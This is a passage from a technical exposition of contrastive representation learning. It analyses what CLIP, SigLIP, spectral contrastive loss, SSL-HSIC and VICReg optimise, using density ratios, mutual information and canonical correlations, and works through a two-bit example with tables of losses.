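They tested the method on data with true mutual information set between 2 and 10 bits, using batches of 64, a size at which plain InfoNCE's estimate cannot exceed 6 bits. Their estimator followed the true values more closely than the alternatives did on Gaussian variables, handwritten digits and embeddings of film reviews. They also used estimated log ratios to predict which proteins interact. The probability of ranking an interacting pair above a non-interacting one was 0.80 for enzymes called kinases and their targets, and 0.97 for signalling molecules and their receptors. Plain InfoNCE cannot do this task because its free function can differ from protein to protein. But better estimates of the ratio did not give better image features.

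For CLIP's two-sided loss there is also a way to remove the constant after training. The density ratio averages 1 over independent pairs, so if the scores are optimal,

    I(X; Z) = E_pair[ s ] - log E_ind[ exp(s) ]

In the two-bit example this is 1.600 - 0.974, or 0.625 nats when subtracted before rounding. The right-hand side is an older bound from Donsker and Varadhan. With a finite sample, though, a few rare high scores can dominate the average of exp(s), and the limit McAllester and Stratos proved applies here too.

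### CLIP solves the two-bit example exactly

The density ratio of the two-bit example is (1 + 0.9 x1 z1)(1 + 0.5 x2 z2). Each product of bits is +1 or -1, so the logarithm of each factor is a constant plus a multiple of that product. The multiple is half the difference between the factor's two possible logarithms, ½ log(1.9/0.1) = 1.472 for the strong link and ½ log(1.5/0.5) = 0.549 for the weak one. Hence

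    log r = -0.974 + 1.472 x1 z1 + 0.549 x2 z2

The constant cancels in CLIP's loss, so the encoders only have to produce the other two terms. Two coordinates are enough:

    a = (0.853 x1, 0.521 x2),   b = (0.853 z1, 0.521 z2),   k = 2.02

Both vectors have length 1, and k a·b equals the required score. No smaller logit scale would work, because the largest and smallest values of log r are 4.04 apart and cosine similarity can vary by at most 2.

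With a large batch the loss is log N - 0.625, or 9.77 nats at CLIP's batch size. CLIP's optimum therefore keeps all the dependence in the example, whereas a two-term expansion of r itself captured only 84% of the mean square contingency. The expansion's third term, 0.45 x1 x2 z1 z2, comes from multiplying the two links, and multiplying ratios corresponds to adding their logarithms.

Not every pair of encoders with the same mutual information does as well. The reason follows from an identity for the large-batch limit, which Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, take from earlier work by Baptista and colleagues. Applied to the embeddings, it reads

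    log N - L_CLIP = I(A; B) - ½ E_A[ KL( p(b|a) ‖ q(b|a) ) ] - ½ E_B[ KL( p(a|b) ‖ q(a|b) ) ]

Here q(b|a), which is proportional to p(b) exp(k a·b), is the model's estimate of the distribution of B given A, and q(a|b) is the corresponding estimate for A given B. CLIP thus maximises the mutual information between its embeddings, minus a penalty for any dependence that an inner product does not express correctly.

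The table applies this to four pairs of unit-length encoders, each with the logit scale that suits it best. All amounts are in nats.

| Encoders | Best logit scale | I(A; B) | log N - L_CLIP, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits, weighted 0.853 and 0.521 | 2.02 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Both bits, equally weighted | 1.73 | 0.625 | 0.541 |
| First bit twice | 1.47 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Mismatched codes, (x1, x1 x2) and (z2, z1 z2) | 0.46 | 0.625 | 0.051 |

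The mismatched codes have the maximum mutual information but almost the worst possible loss. Equal weighting adds 0.08 nats to the loss because a single logit scale has to fit both a strong link and a weak one. Any invertible encoder maximises mutual information, but the penalty in CLIP's loss still distinguishes between such encoders.

### When the encoders cannot fit the ratio

CLIP's scores are limited because its vectors have length 1 and a finite number d of coordinates, and its logit scale is at most 100.

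Requiring unit length does very little on its own to restrict the scores CLIP can produce. If vectors u(x) and v(z), with lengths of at most U and V, produce the right scores, we can divide u by U and v by V and then add two coordinates to each vector. The first brings the length of u/U up to 1 and is zero for v/V, and the second brings the length of v/V up to 1 and is zero for u/U. This only multiplies the inner products by 1/(UV), which a logit scale of UV cancels. Unit length therefore requires at most two extra coordinates, if the logit scale can be as large as necessary.

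Stuart and Wolf prove that a model with two separate encoders can approximate any joint distribution with finite mutual information arbitrarily closely in KL divergence, provided its width can grow. If the encoders' outputs have unit length, the result also requires a learnable temperature. The theorem shows that such encoders exist, but not that training finds them or how wide they must be.

A fixed embedding width d can restrict CLIP severely. Gupta and colleagues point out that a table of CLIP scores for any set of images and captions has rank at most d + 1, even with an added constant, whereas a table of log ratios can have a far higher rank. CLIP's optimum is then the approximation with the smallest KL penalty. In the two-bit example, an embedding with a single coordinate and length 1 can only be +1 or -1. The best such embedding copies the strong bit, which reaches 0.495 nats but captures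 none of the weak dependence.

The cap on the logit scale k lets scores differ by up to 200, which corresponds to density ratios r that differ by a factor of e^200. That is enough for any positive ratio one is likely to meet, but not for pairs that never occur together, because log r is then minus infinity and no finite score is optimal. If every true caption already outscores its rivals, raising k always lowers the loss, and only the cap stops it. A finite training set in which nothing repeats is such a case, so the minimiser on the training data would treat every unseen combination as impossible. The scores can resemble the log ratio of the underlying distribution only because the encoders cannot easily memorise the pairs.

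The width d and the cap on k also interact. Suppose d = 2 and M unrelated image-caption pairs are evenly spaced around a circle, with each image at the same point as its caption. At k = 100 and M = 10, the log-probability of the true caption is 19 nats higher than that of its nearest neighbours. At M = 100 the margin is only 0.2 nats, so the model gives a neighbouring caption 82% of the probability it gives the true one. A space of several hundred dimensions can hold many thousands of nearly perpendicular vectors, so the margin stays close to 100 nats.

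### The optimum of the sigmoid loss

In a batch of N pairs, SigLIP's sigmoid loss classifies N matched and N(N - 1) mismatched combinations one by one, so the odds that a given combination is a match are r(x, z) / (N - 1). The loss is lowest when the score equals the logarithm of these odds:

    s*(x, z) = log r(x, z) - log(N - 1)

The classification task of Ryu and colleagues gives the same answer with a single candidate and an anchor weight of N - 1. Here the scores have no free constant, so the model needs a bias, a learned number added to every score. In the two-bit example with a batch of 32,768, the bias would have to be -11.37, and the encoders and logit scale that minimise CLIP's loss would also minimise this one.

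At its optimum the sigmoid loss measures another Jensen-Shannon divergence, between true pairs and independent pairs, with weights of 1/N and (N - 1)/N. This is not the mutual information either, but averaging the optimal scores over true pairs and adding log(N - 1) recovers it. The two losses have the same optimal scores up to a constant, but they penalise errors differently, so encoders that cannot fit the density ratio may learn different solutions.

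### Evidence that trained models approach a common target

If log r is the target, two models that reach the optimum on the same data must have the same inner products, up to a constant and a change of scale. Gupta and colleagues extend this to models trained on different datasets. They assume that each dataset comes from filtering images and captions separately from one underlying distribution, and that either the rate at which captions pass the filter does not depend on the image, or the rate at which images pass does not depend on the caption. Filtering then changes log r only by a constant. If the inner products of two models agree and the images are varied enough, their unit-length embeddings can differ only by a rotation or reflection, which is the same for images and text.

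They tested this on three pairs of models: OpenAI's CLIP and a CLIP model trained on the open dataset LAION-400M; CLIP and SigLIP; and CLIP and FLAVA, another image-text model. They fitted a rotation from one model's embeddings to the other's, using only image embeddings of pet photographs. The cosine similarity between the two models' embeddings of the same image rose from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same rotation also greatly improved the match between the text embeddings, and 10 to 15 classes of pet were enough to fit it. More flexible maps matched the image embeddings better but carried over poorly to the text.

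This supports a shared target, but it does not show that the target is log r, since similar networks could make the same approximation errors. The assumption about filtering is also doubtful for one pair of models. LAION-400M contains image-text pairs selected using CLIP, so the filter depended on images and captions jointly and may have made the second model more similar to the first.

*Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the probability that a matching caption outranks a random one falls short of its best achievable value by at most a constant times the square root of the excess loss. In the two-bit example, the best achievable probability is 0.7875. Weighting the bits equally gives an excess loss of 0.08 nats and lowers the probability to 0.7625, because it ties captions that match only the strong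 bit with captions that match only the weak one.

According to Mehta and Harchaoui, Oko and colleagues (2025) also work out which property of the data distribution CLIP's objective learns. They then predict accuracy on later tasks, assuming that the prompts and the later data are ideal.

The weighted inner product of Mehta and Harchaoui's ideal encoders approximates r, while the inner product at CLIP's optimum approximates log r. In the two-bit example, their encoders need three coordinates to match the target exactly, and CLIP's need two. Up to a constant, the two targets are nearly equal only when r is close to 1, because log r is then close to r - 1.

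## When does CLIP's loss reduce to a covariance objective?

When the density ratio r stays close to 1, CLIP's loss can be approximated by one that depends on the two encoders only through the means and covariance matrices of their embeddings. Minimising this simpler loss maximises a sum of squared canonical correlations. Several theories of contrastive learning use this approximation or a loss equivalent to it. Measured CLIP scores suggest that trained models lie well outside the range where the approximation is accurate.

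### Expanding the loss to second order

To shorten the formulas, let a and b include the logit scale, so that each is a unit vector multiplied by √k and the score is s = a·b. In a large batch, the average of exp(s) over the N captions approaches its expected value over independently drawn captions. The image half of the loss becomes

    L_image - log N = -E_pair[ s ] + E_x[ log E_z'[ exp( s(x, z') ) ] ]

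where z' is a caption drawn independently of the image x. The expansion simplifies the logarithm.

1. For a given image, let m(x) be the average score over independent captions and v(x) the variance of that score.
2. Write exp(s) as exp(m) exp(s - m), and approximate the second factor by 1 + (s - m) + ½(s - m)². Averaging over captions removes the middle term and leaves 1 + ½v(x).
3. Approximate log(1 + ½v) by ½v. The logarithm in the loss is then m(x) + ½v(x).
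4. Averaged over images, m(x) is the mean score of independent pairs. Subtracting the mean score of true pairs gives -tr(S_AB), where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix.
5. The variance of a·b over captions is a^T S_BB a. Its average over images is tr(S_AA S_BB) + μ_A^T S_BB μ_A, where μ_A is the mean image embedding.

The text half gives the same result with A and B exchanged. Averaging the two halves yields

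    L_CLIP - log N ≈ -tr(S_AB) + ½ tr(S_AA S_BB) + ¼ ( μ_A^T S_BB μ_A + μ_B^T S_AA μ_B )

If both embeddings have mean zero, the last bracket vanishes and leaves the covariance objective:

    L_2 = -tr(S_AB) + ½ tr(S_AA S_BB)

The first term rewards covariance between matching coordinates of A and B. The second sums the entrywise products of S_AA and S_BB, so it grows when both branches vary strongly in the same directions. Constant encoders make both terms zero, which agrees with their exact loss of log N.

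The bracket with the means is never negative, so centring the embeddings can only help within the approximation. In the exact loss, centring has other effects, because it changes each score by a function of the image plus a function of the caption, and only one of the two cancels in each half of the loss. Xu and Zheng prove that the loss of an ordinary classifier depends only on the centred features, but this is because the classifier learns a bias for each class that absorbs the difference, and CLIP has no such biases.

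### The minimum is a sum of squared canonical correlations

The covariance objective measures how well the inner product a·b fits r - 1. For centred embeddings, expanding a square and applying the conversion rule between independent and true pairs gives

    E_ind[ (r - 1 - a·b)² ] = C - 2 tr(S_AB) + tr(S_AA S_BB)

where C is the mean square contingency. The right-hand side is C + 2 L_2, and C depends only on the data. Minimising L_2 is therefore a least-squares fit of a·b to r - 1.

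With d coordinates, a·b can be any sum of d products of a function of x and a function of z. The Eckart-Young theorem states that the best such approximation keeps the d largest terms of the singular value decomposition. Hence, at the minimum,

    a·b = Σ_{k≤d} σ_k f_k(x) g_k(z)     and     L_2 = -½ Σ_{k≤d} σ_k²

In this approximation, then, CLIP does maximise dependence. It captures as much of the mean square contingency as d coordinates can hold.

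The solution determines the inner products but not the embeddings. Multiplying every a by an invertible matrix M and every b by the inverse transpose of M leaves a·b, and therefore both terms of L_2, unchanged. So the coordinates of A can be strongly correlated at the optimum, as long as B is transformed to keep the inner products the same. By contrast, solutions to the constrained problem of Michaeli and colleagues can differ only by a shared rotation.

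However, the objective does not reward redundancy. In the two-bit example, encoders that output the first bit twice reach at best -0.405, while encoders that keep both bits reach -0.53. Each value is minus half the sum of squared linear canonical correlations, which is 0.81 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. A result of Xu and Zheng explains this relationship. When each encoder ends in a trainable linear layer, the best inner product is the best fit to r - 1 among functions that are linear in the features below that layer. CLIP's encoders end in a linear layer, but CLIP then rescales the output to unit length.

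### Two objectives that take the same form

Researchers had proposed this objective for paired data before CLIP existed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient Approach to Informative Feature Extraction from Multimodal Data*, wanted features with high canonical correlations but without the usual constraint that the coordinates of each branch be exactly uncorrelated with variance 1. Enforcing that constraint requires inverting or decomposing a covariance matrix, which is slow and numerically unstable for wide embeddings. They derived a replacement from the low-rank approximation above and called it Soft-HGR, after Hirschfeld, Gebelein and Rényi, who developed the maximal correlation. It maximises

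    E[ f(X)·g(Z) ] - ½ tr( cov(f) cov(g) )

over features f and g with mean zero. This is exactly -L_2. They estimated the covariances from each batch, which worked best in their tests, and reported stable training even for very wide embeddings.

Xu and Zheng use the name H-score for a slightly different version, which replaces the covariances in the penalty with uncentred second moments. The two versions agree when the features have mean zero, and both have the maximum ½ Σ_{k≤d} σ_k². Xu and Zheng also show that when the input and the label are weakly dependent, the average log-likelihood of a softmax classifier equals a constant plus the H-score. The classifier's loss has the same form as one of the two terms in CLIP's loss. They warn that for stronger dependence the best features can differ from the low-rank solution. *On Universal Features for High-Dimensional Learning and Inference*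 (2019) had already characterised the best parameters of softmax regression under the same weak-dependence assumption.

The H-score can still be informative about networks trained with the ordinary loss. *An Information Theoretic Interpretation to Deep Neural Networks* (2019) computed it for the last hidden layer of several ImageNet classifiers, with a correction for overfitting, and found it consistent with their accuracy. This does not mean that the networks had maximised the H-score.

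The spectral contrastive loss reaches the same form from graph theory. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, imagine a graph whose nodes are all possible altered copies of all images. The weight of the edge between two copies is the probability of drawing them as a pair from one image. Spectral clustering, a classical way to divide a graph into groups, would use the top eigenvectors of the graph's normalised weight matrix as embeddings. That matrix is far too large to store, so HaoChen and colleagues train a network f to approximate its factors, with the loss

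    L_spec = -2 E_pair[ f(x)·f(x+) ] + E_ind[ ( f(x)·f(x-) )² ]

Here x+ is another copy of the same image, and x- is a copy of an independently drawn image. The derivation repeats the least-squares argument with target r instead of r - 1. The same algebra works with two different encoders. If the embeddings have mean zero, L_spec equals 2 L_2.

Without centring, the best embedding uses one coordinate for the constant function, whose singular value is 1. In the two-bit example, the best uncentred embedding of width 3 reaches -(1 + 0.81 + 0.25) = -2.06, and reaching the lowest possible value, -2.2625, requires width 4.

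HaoChen and colleagues prove that these embeddings support accurate classification. They assume that the network can represent a minimiser of the loss, and that the best possible classifier can recover an image's label from a single altered copy with error at most α. They also assume that the graph has at most m clusters, meaning that any division into m + 1 groups leaves some group with at least a share ρ of its edge weight leading outside. If the embedding has more than 2m coordinates, and at least two per class, a linear classifier trained on it has error at most of the order of α/ρ², ignoring logarithmic factors. Multiplying the embeddings by an invertible matrix does not affect this result, because the linear classifier can undo it.

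The proof concerns the graph of all possible images. HaoChen and colleagues note that the graph of a finite training set would be nearly empty, since two training images almost never produce the same altered copy. CLIP's training pairs have the same memorisation problem. HaoChen and colleagues respond that networks of limited capacity trained on the sample approximately decompose the full graph.

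They also report that the loss performs about as well as SimCLR without needing a large batch. However, it averages squares, whereas SimCLR and CLIP take the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, therefore call it a modified objective. The guarantee applies to InfoNCE only to the extent that the second-order expansion holds.

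### Where the expansion fails in the two-bit example

Suppose the score is w1 x1 z1 + w2 x2 z2. In the large-batch limit, the exact loss and its expansion are

    exact:      -0.9 w1 - 0.5 w2 + log cosh(w1) + log cosh(w2)
    expansion:  -0.9 w1 - 0.5 w2 + ½ w1² + ½ w2²

The exact loss has its minimum at the weights in log r, 1.472 and 0.549, while the expansion has its minimum at the correlations themselves, 0.9 and 0.5. For large w, log cosh(w) grows only in proportion to w, so the expansion penalises large scores too heavily. It underestimates the weight of the strong link by 39% and that of the weak link by 9%.

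The expansion also gives the wrong embedding width. The covariance objective needs a third coordinate, for the product of the two bits, to reach its minimum of -½ × 1.2625 = -0.631, whereas the exact CLIP loss reaches its minimum with only two. The table gives both losses for three sets of scores.

| Weights on x1 z1, x2 z2 and x1 x2 z1 z2 | Expansion | Exact loss minus log N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0 (best of width 2 in the expansion) | -0.530 | -0.580 |
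| 0.9, 0.5, 0.45 (best of width 3 in the expansion) | -0.631 | -0.554 |
| 1.472, 0.549, 0 (exact optimum) | -0.365 | -0.625 |

Adding the third coordinate lowers the expanded loss by 0.101 but raises the exact loss by 0.026. The true optimum also scores worst under the expansion. The expansion's minimum, -0.631, is close to the exact minimum, -0.625, only by coincidence. The expansion underestimates the strong bit's contribution (0.405 nats instead of 0.495), and the product term makes up the difference, although it adds no information beyond the two bits.

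The disagreement nearly disappears when the links are weak. If z1 and z2 match their partners with probabilities 0.55 and 0.525, the correlations are 0.1 and 0.05. The exact weights are 0.1003 and 0.0500, and the product term contributes only 0.2% of the mean square contingency.

### How strong is the dependence in trained CLIP models?

The expansion assumes that one image's scores against independent captions vary little. These scores are cosine similarities multiplied by CLIP's logit scale, which starts at about 14 and is capped at 100. Published scores suggest that trained models have scales near the cap. *Modest-Align* (2025) defines similarity as the cosine divided by the temperature and reports an average of 30.48 for matched pairs in the COCO dataset and 28.80 in two others. At a scale of 100, these correspond to cosines of about 0.3.

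*Generative AI for Visualizing Highway Construction Hazards Through Synthetic Images* (2026) reports cosines for 22,200 mismatched pairs of texts and generated images, with a mean of 0.178 and a standard deviation of 0.044. Matched pairs had a mean of 0.243. At a logit scale of 100, the mismatched scores have a standard deviation of 4.4 and a variance of about 19.

That variance pools all the pairs, so it includes differences between the average scores of different images, which the variance for a single image leaves out. The expansion uses the average of v over the two halves of the loss, which must lie between half the pooled variance and all of it, or between 9.7 and 19.4. In the two-bit example, a variance of 2.5 at the exact optimum was enough to put the expansion off by 0.26 nats.

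The measurement comes from one narrow subject, where mismatched texts and images still have much in common, and the spread of cosines may be different on CLIP's training data. But for the variance to be 1, the cosines would need a standard deviation of 0.01, less than a quarter of the measured value. At CLIP's starting scale, the measured spread would give a variance of at most 0.4, so the expansion may describe the beginning of training better than the end.

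The covariance form can hold even when the scores have a large variance. If an image's scores follow a Gaussian distribution over independent captions, the errors in steps 2 and 3 cancel, and log E[exp(s)] equals m + ½v exactly. Linear encoders without length normalisation produce such scores from jointly Gaussian data, however strong the dependence, so the covariance objective is their exact loss in an infinite batch. It still misses some of the dependence. With one canonical correlation of 0.9, the best linear encoders account for 0.405 of the 0.830 nats of mutual information.

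The Gaussian exception offers limited help for real batches. When the scores s have variance v, the average of exp(s) comes mostly from captions that score about v above the mean, which is √v standard deviations. That is 3.1 standard deviations for a variance of 9.7 and 4.4 for a variance of 19.4. If the scores were Gaussian, a batch of 32,768 captions would contain about 30 that score so high in the first case and usually none in the second. The batch average would then depend on a few extreme captions, and a covariance matrix contains little information about those.

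The other assumption, that the embeddings have mean zero, also fails. *CLIPScore* (2021) found no negative cosines between images and captions in four collections. The cosines of independent pairs would average zero if the embeddings were centred, but those of the mismatched construction pairs averaged 0.178. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that the image and text embeddings lie on two separate ellipsoid shells, neither centred at the origin. They argue that the offset helps CLIP embed examples according to their uncertainty, because common concepts often appear among the supposedly mismatched pairs. The second-order loss cannot account for this benefit, because its terms in the means can only increase the loss.

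Another approximation starts from the opposite assumption, that the model strongly favours the true pair. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023) state in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models* that, after training, the exponentials of all the mismatched scores usually sum to less than a tenth of the exponential of the true pair's score. If u is this ratio, then log(1 + u) ≈ u, and the loss becomes an average of exponentials of score differences, which does not reduce to covariances. The two approximations can't both hold for a given image, because the weak-dependence expansion treats all captions in the batch as almost equally plausible, while this one gives the true caption over 90% of the probability.

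Zhou and colleagues then replace the mismatched embeddings with their mean, which turns the score into (a - ½μ_A)·(b - ½μ_B). With means estimated from 100 unlabelled examples, this raised the share of searches that ranked a correct match first by an average of 1.1 percentage points across three models, and by up to 2.2 points for CLIP. Partial centring therefore improves search with a trained CLIP model, even though training does not centre its embeddings.

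A higher temperature (a lower logit scale) would bring a model closer to the weak-dependence case. However, *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports that raising the temperature of InfoNCE left the coordinates of the embedding more correlated and lowered accuracy. The loss weights all mismatched examples almost equally at high temperatures but gives most of the weight to the most similar ones at low temperatures.

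### InfoNCE as dependence on image identity

Li and colleagues use the same expansion to argue that InfoNCE works because it approximates a kernel measure of dependence, not because it bounds mutual information. Their setting is the image-only one, in which a single encoder embeds several altered copies of each image. They ask how strongly the embedding A of a copy depends on Y, the identity of the source image, which is simply its position in the dataset. Their loss, SSL-HSIC, is

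    L = -HSIC(A, Y) + γ √HSIC(A, A)

The first term rewards embeddings that reveal which image they came from, and the second penalises variation in the kernel values between embeddings. Because of the square root, multiplying the kernel by a constant scales both terms equally.

Because Y is only a label, HSIC(A, Y) takes a simple form. Let κ be the kernel on embeddings, and let the kernel on identities equal N for two copies of the same image and 0 otherwise, where N is now the number of images in the dataset. Written with kernels, HSIC has three terms:

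1. The average of the product of the two kernels over random pairs of copies. A random pair shares its image with probability 1/N, which cancels the factor N and leaves the average of κ over copies of the same image.
2. Minus twice the average of κ over independent copies, because the identity kernel averages 1.
3. Plus the average of κ over independent copies, for the same reason.

The sum is

    HSIC(A, Y) = E_same[ κ(a, a') ] - E_ind[ κ(a, a') ]

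so dependence on identity is the amount by which copies of one image resemble each other more than copies of different images do. A constant encoder scores zero.

With the linear kernel κ(a, a') = a·a', HSIC(A, Y) becomes tr(S_AB), where A and B are the embeddings of two copies, and HSIC(A, A) becomes tr(S_AA S_AA). Both terms of the covariance objective are therefore HSICs, and replacing γ√HSIC(A, A) with ½ HSIC(A, A) turns SSL-HSIC into L_2.

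This reading depends on the shared encoder. When two copies of an image are generated independently by the same random process, tr(S_AB) is the variance across images of their average embeddings, so it cannot be negative. CLIP has two different encoders, so tr(S_AB) can be negative even when the embeddings are perfectly dependent, for example when B = -A. For CLIP, the fit to r - 1 must therefore provide the link between the covariance objective and dependence.

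Li and colleagues expand InfoNCE for a general kernel, in the same way as in steps 1 to 3, and obtain -HSIC(A, Y) plus half the average variance of the kernel values. They also prove an inequality that does not require a small variance. If the scores lie between -M and M, with M at least 1, then

    -HSIC(A, Y) + γ HSIC(A, A) ≤ L_InfoNCE - log N + E[ (γv)² / (1 + γv) ],   γ = (2M - 1) / (4M²)

The paper's appendix prints the last term with the wrong sign, but the inequality it starts from gives this version. At SimCLR's temperature of 0.1, M is 10 and γ is 0.0475. At CLIP's maximum scale, M is 100 and γ falls to 0.005, a hundredth of the ½ in the expansion. With a variance of 19, the penalty is at most 0.1 nats in the bound, compared with almost 10 in the expansion. The bound still holds, but it places almost no limit on how far the embeddings spread.

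In their own loss, Li and colleagues used γ = 3, which strongly discourages sorting images into only a few clusters. Suppose an encoder sorts all images into K equally common and equally distant clusters, and always sends copies of one image to the same cluster. Up to a constant factor from the kernel, HSIC(A, Y) is (K - 1)/K and √HSIC(A, A) is √(K - 1)/K. The loss is then lower than a constant encoder's loss of zero only if K is more than 10.

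### What SSL-HSIC achieved

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 1,000 epochs and then fitted a linear classifier to the frozen network. They used a kernel that falls off slowly with distance, and approximated it with 512 random features so that the cost grew only in proportion to the batch size. Some runs added a target network, a second copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the first's. BYOL, a method that uses no mismatched pairs, relies on this device to avoid collapse. The results date from 2021:

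| Method | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 69.3% |
| SSL-HSIC without target network | 72.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% |
| BYOL | 74.3% |
| SSL-HSIC with target network | 74.8% |
| SwAV, a clustering method | 75.3% |
| Training with labels | 75.9% |

SSL-HSIC trained successfully without a target network, though adding one gained 2.6 points. The dependence term does not explain this gain, and Li and colleagues say the reason for it is not yet well understood. When they fine-tuned on 1% of the labels, the version without a target network reached 45.3%, behind SimCLR at 48.3% and Barlow Twins at 55.0%.

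A comparison within their own code is more relevant to the theory. After 100 epochs without a target network, SSL-HSIC reached 66.7% and InfoNCE 66.0%. SSL-HSIC depends only on covariances when its kernel is linear, and that version reached 65.3%. A covariance objective can therefore come within a point of InfoNCE on this benchmark, even though InfoNCE has a different optimum when dependence is strong. Nonlinear kernels added 1.4 points, so going beyond covariances helped a little. The small differences don't show that InfoNCE succeeds by approximating HSIC, because losses with different optima can produce features of similar quality.

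## What does VICReg maximise between its two branches?

VICReg's loss depends on the two embeddings only through their means and covariance matrices. This is exact however strong the dependence between the branches, whereas CLIP's loss takes that form only under an approximation. The remaining questions are which function of the covariances VICReg maximises and whether a lower loss always means more dependence between the branches.

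### One reward and two penalties

Multiplying out the squared distance in the invariance term gives

    E‖A - B‖² = tr(S_AA) + tr(S_BB) - 2 tr(S_AB) + ‖mean(A) - mean(B)‖²

The variance and covariance terms ignore the means, so an encoder can remove the last term at no cost by adding a constant to its output. Leaving out the small constant ε, the loss becomes

    loss = -2λ tr(S_AB) + P(S_AA) + P(S_BB)
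    P(S) = λ tr(S) + (μ/d) Σ_j max(0, 1 - √S_jj) + (ν/d) Σ_{i≠j} (S_ij)²

Only the first term involves both branches. It rewards covariance between matching coordinates of A and B, but not between different ones, such as the first coordinate of A and the second of B. Each branch also has a penalty that depends only on its own covariance matrix.

In the two-bit example with the published weights (λ = μ = 25, ν = 1), copying both bits gives a trace of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, a reward of 70 and a penalty of 50 per branch, for a loss of 30. Repeating the first bit gives a trace of 1.8, a reward of 90 and a penalty of 51 per branch, for a loss of 12. Replacing the weak bit with a second copy of the strong one therefore raises the reward by 20 and the total penalty by only 2.

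### Linear encoders and canonical correlation analysis

Classical canonical correlation analysis (CCA) restricts the search for canonical correlations to linear functions of X and Z. Here σ_1, σ_2 and so on are the correlations it finds. *Unconstrained Stochastic CCA* (Chapman, Lawry Aguila and Wells, 2023) proves that linear encoders trained with VICReg solve a version of this problem, assuming that the top d canonical correlations are positive.

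1. Split each linear encoder into two stages. The first produces R variables, uncorrelated and with variance 1, such that the r-th variable from X has correlation ρ_r with the r-th from Z and none with the others. The second stage mixes these R variables into d coordinates, using a matrix T_A in one branch and T_B in the other.
2. The within-branch covariances are then T_A^T T_A and T_B^T T_B, so the penalties depend only on the mixing matrices.
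3. At the optimum the two branches mix in the same way. The reward is an inner product of T_A and T_B, weighted by the ρ_r. Completing the square shows that the loss of a mismatched pair equals the average loss of the two matched pairs, (T_A, T_A) and (T_B, T_B), plus a squared distance between T_A and T_B. One of the matched pairs must therefore do at least as well.
4. With a common matrix T, the reward is 2λ Σ_r ρ_r t_r, where t_r is the sum of squares of the r-th row of T.
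5. Now keep T and replace the R variables with the top R canonical variables of the whole inputs. The penalties stay the same, and the reward rises unless the old variables already had the highest possible correlations.

The last step relies on interlacing. If an encoder restricts the inputs to R linear combinations on each side, the r-th canonical correlation among those combinations cannot exceed σ_r. The r-th canonical correlation is the highest score any r-dimensional family of directions can achieve, where a family's score is that of its worst member. Restricting the directions leaves fewer families to choose from, so the highest score cannot increase.

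Every optimal pair of linear encoders therefore spans a top canonical subspace of some dimension R ≤ d. The lowest achievable loss depends on the data only through σ_1, ..., σ_d, and it never increases when one of them rises. To that extent, VICReg maximises dependence. But this minimum can stay the same when a canonical correlation rises, and R can be smaller than d. Both happen in the two-bit example.

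### Why sharing weights costs nothing in theory

Most VICReg models use one network for both branches, although CCA in general needs different directions for X and Z. Chapman and colleagues show that shared weights are enough for linear encoders when X and Z are independently altered copies of one original. The cross-covariance matrix of the inputs is then the covariance matrix of the average altered copy of each original, so projecting both copies onto the same direction never gives a negative covariance. If the best directions u and v for the two branches differed, projecting both copies onto v - u would give a negative covariance.

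A shared linear encoder cannot always match the correlations that separate encoders obtain, even when X and Z are symmetric. Suppose each input has two coordinates, and the first coordinate of each copy correlates only with the second coordinate of the other, with correlation ρ. Separate encoders can swap the coordinates in one branch and obtain two correlations of ρ. A shared linear encoder obtains ρ from the sum of the coordinates but -ρ from their difference.

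The two-bit example satisfies the stronger condition. If x and z are both noisy copies of a hidden pair of bits, and the noise in each copy flips the first bit with probability 2.6% and the second with probability 14.6%, then x1 and z1 have correlation 0.9, and x2 and z2 have correlation 0.5.

In practice, separate weights gave lower accuracy than shared ones (66.5% against 68.6%) when Bardes and colleagues trained two ResNet-50 branches on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The theorem covers only the best possible encoders under the true distribution, where the two arrangements do equally well, so the gap must come from nonlinear networks, finite data or the training process. Chapman and colleagues suggest that sharing weights acts as a regulariser.

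### From linear encoders to deep networks

The linear result also holds for any network that ends in a linear layer, as VICReg's expander does. With the earlier layers fixed, their outputs are the inputs to a linear VICReg problem, which the last layer must solve at a global optimum. The loss there is the same function of canonical correlations as before, but computed between the learned features of the two branches. The earlier layers can lower the loss only by changing those correlations.

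Chapman and colleagues therefore interpret VICReg as a form of deep CCA, a family of methods that train neural networks to produce highly correlated outputs. The interpretation applies to the expander's output, not to the layer that users keep. It also describes only global optima, which training may not reach.

### VICReg's solution of the two-bit example

The linear theorem, applied to the three features x1, x2 and x1 x2, covers every encoder of the two bits, including deep ones. The table below gives the losses for two coordinates and the published weights. The middle column follows the paper's equations, and the last follows its pseudocode, which averages the squared distance over coordinates instead of summing it.

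| Encoders | Mutual information (bits) | Loss, equations | Loss, pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant outputs | 0 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Copy both bits | 0.902 | 30 | 15 |
| Copy both bits, each at its best scale | 0.902 | 23.75 | 15 |
| First bit twice | 0.714 | 12 | 7 |

The third row accounts for the variance term being only a penalty. Under the equations, a weak bit with standard deviation m adds 25 m² to the loss through disagreement and 25 (1 - m) through the variance term. The sum is lowest at m = 0.5, where it is 6.25 less than at m = 1. The strong bit disagrees so rarely that its best standard deviation is 1. Under the pseudocode, the disagreement term is half as large, and both bits keep a standard deviation of 1.

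Repeating the first bit gives a lower loss in either version, by 11.75 under the equations and by 8 under the pseudocode. A separate tutorial on the Weights & Biases website implements the loss with the same averaging and also halves each branch's variance term. The best code with both bits then has a loss of 11.875, still well above the duplicate's 7. The next calculation shows that the duplicate is the best of all encoders in each version, so VICReg's loss here is lowest for a code that discards about a fifth of the shared information.

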